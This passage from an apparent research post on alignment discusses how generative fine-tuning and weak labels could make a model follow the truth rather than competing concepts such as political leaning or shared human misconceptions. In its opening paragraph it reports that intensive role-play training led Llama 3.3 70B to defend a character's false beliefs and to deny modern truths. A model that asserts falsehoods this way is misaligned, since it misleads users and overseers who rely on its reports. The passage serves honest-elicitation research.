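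More intensive role-play training can alter the truth representation, as training a model to be malicious did. The intensive version combined the role-play training described earlier with training on a written account of each character's worldview and on self-descriptions in the character's voice. After intensive training, Llama 3.3 70B stood by the character's false beliefs 62 percent of the time when challenged, compared with 14 percent after ordinary role-play training. It also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. Generative fine-tuning on text written by people with a shared misconception might have a similar effect, although the procedure is different.

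### From competing features to generative fine-tuning

The sun poems and the political claims illustrate why generative fine-tuning has to raise the salience of the truth more than that of the competing concept. Extra text would help on the sun-poem task if it taught the model that the developers like poems about the sun, but it would hurt on the political claims if it made political leaning even easier to find.

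The experiments are less informative about how large that difference must be, because most of these methods use no labels on the target task, whereas generative fine-tuning is followed by training on weak labels. Those labels can overcome a strong preference for an unrelated concept. Suppose a model starts with a 50-nat preference for political leaning over accuracy, and political leaning predicts the labels no better than chance. If the supervisor is right 80 percent of the time, each label shifts the preference toward accuracy by about 0.19 nats on average, so about 260 labels would remove it. Failures caused by politics or punctuation may therefore exaggerate the danger for a student that also gets weak labels.

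Labels don't help in this way when the competing concept is human belief. Generative fine-tuning then has to separate the truth from human belief without that help, which is the hardest part of the task and the part these experiments test least directly.

Harris and colleagues suggest using the belief concept instead of suppressing it. Their method trains a model under different standards of oversight and tells it which standard applies. This encourages the model to distinguish a careless engineer from an excellent one. When developers use the model, they ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would accept. But the model would report a flaw that no engineer could find only if its concept of an ideal evaluator went beyond the best human reviewer it has learned about.

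The datasets from these studies would make it fairly easy to test generative fine-tuning. Researchers could train one copy of a model on fact-checking articles with the verdicts removed, and another on partisan commentary about the same subjects. They could then give both copies the same weak labels and test them on claims where political leaning and accuracy conflict. If the fact-checking copy followed accuracy more often, that would show that the choice of text can affect whether a model follows the truth or a concept that naturally competes with it. A harder test would replace political leaning with misconceptions that all the labelers share, and remove every correction of them from the text.
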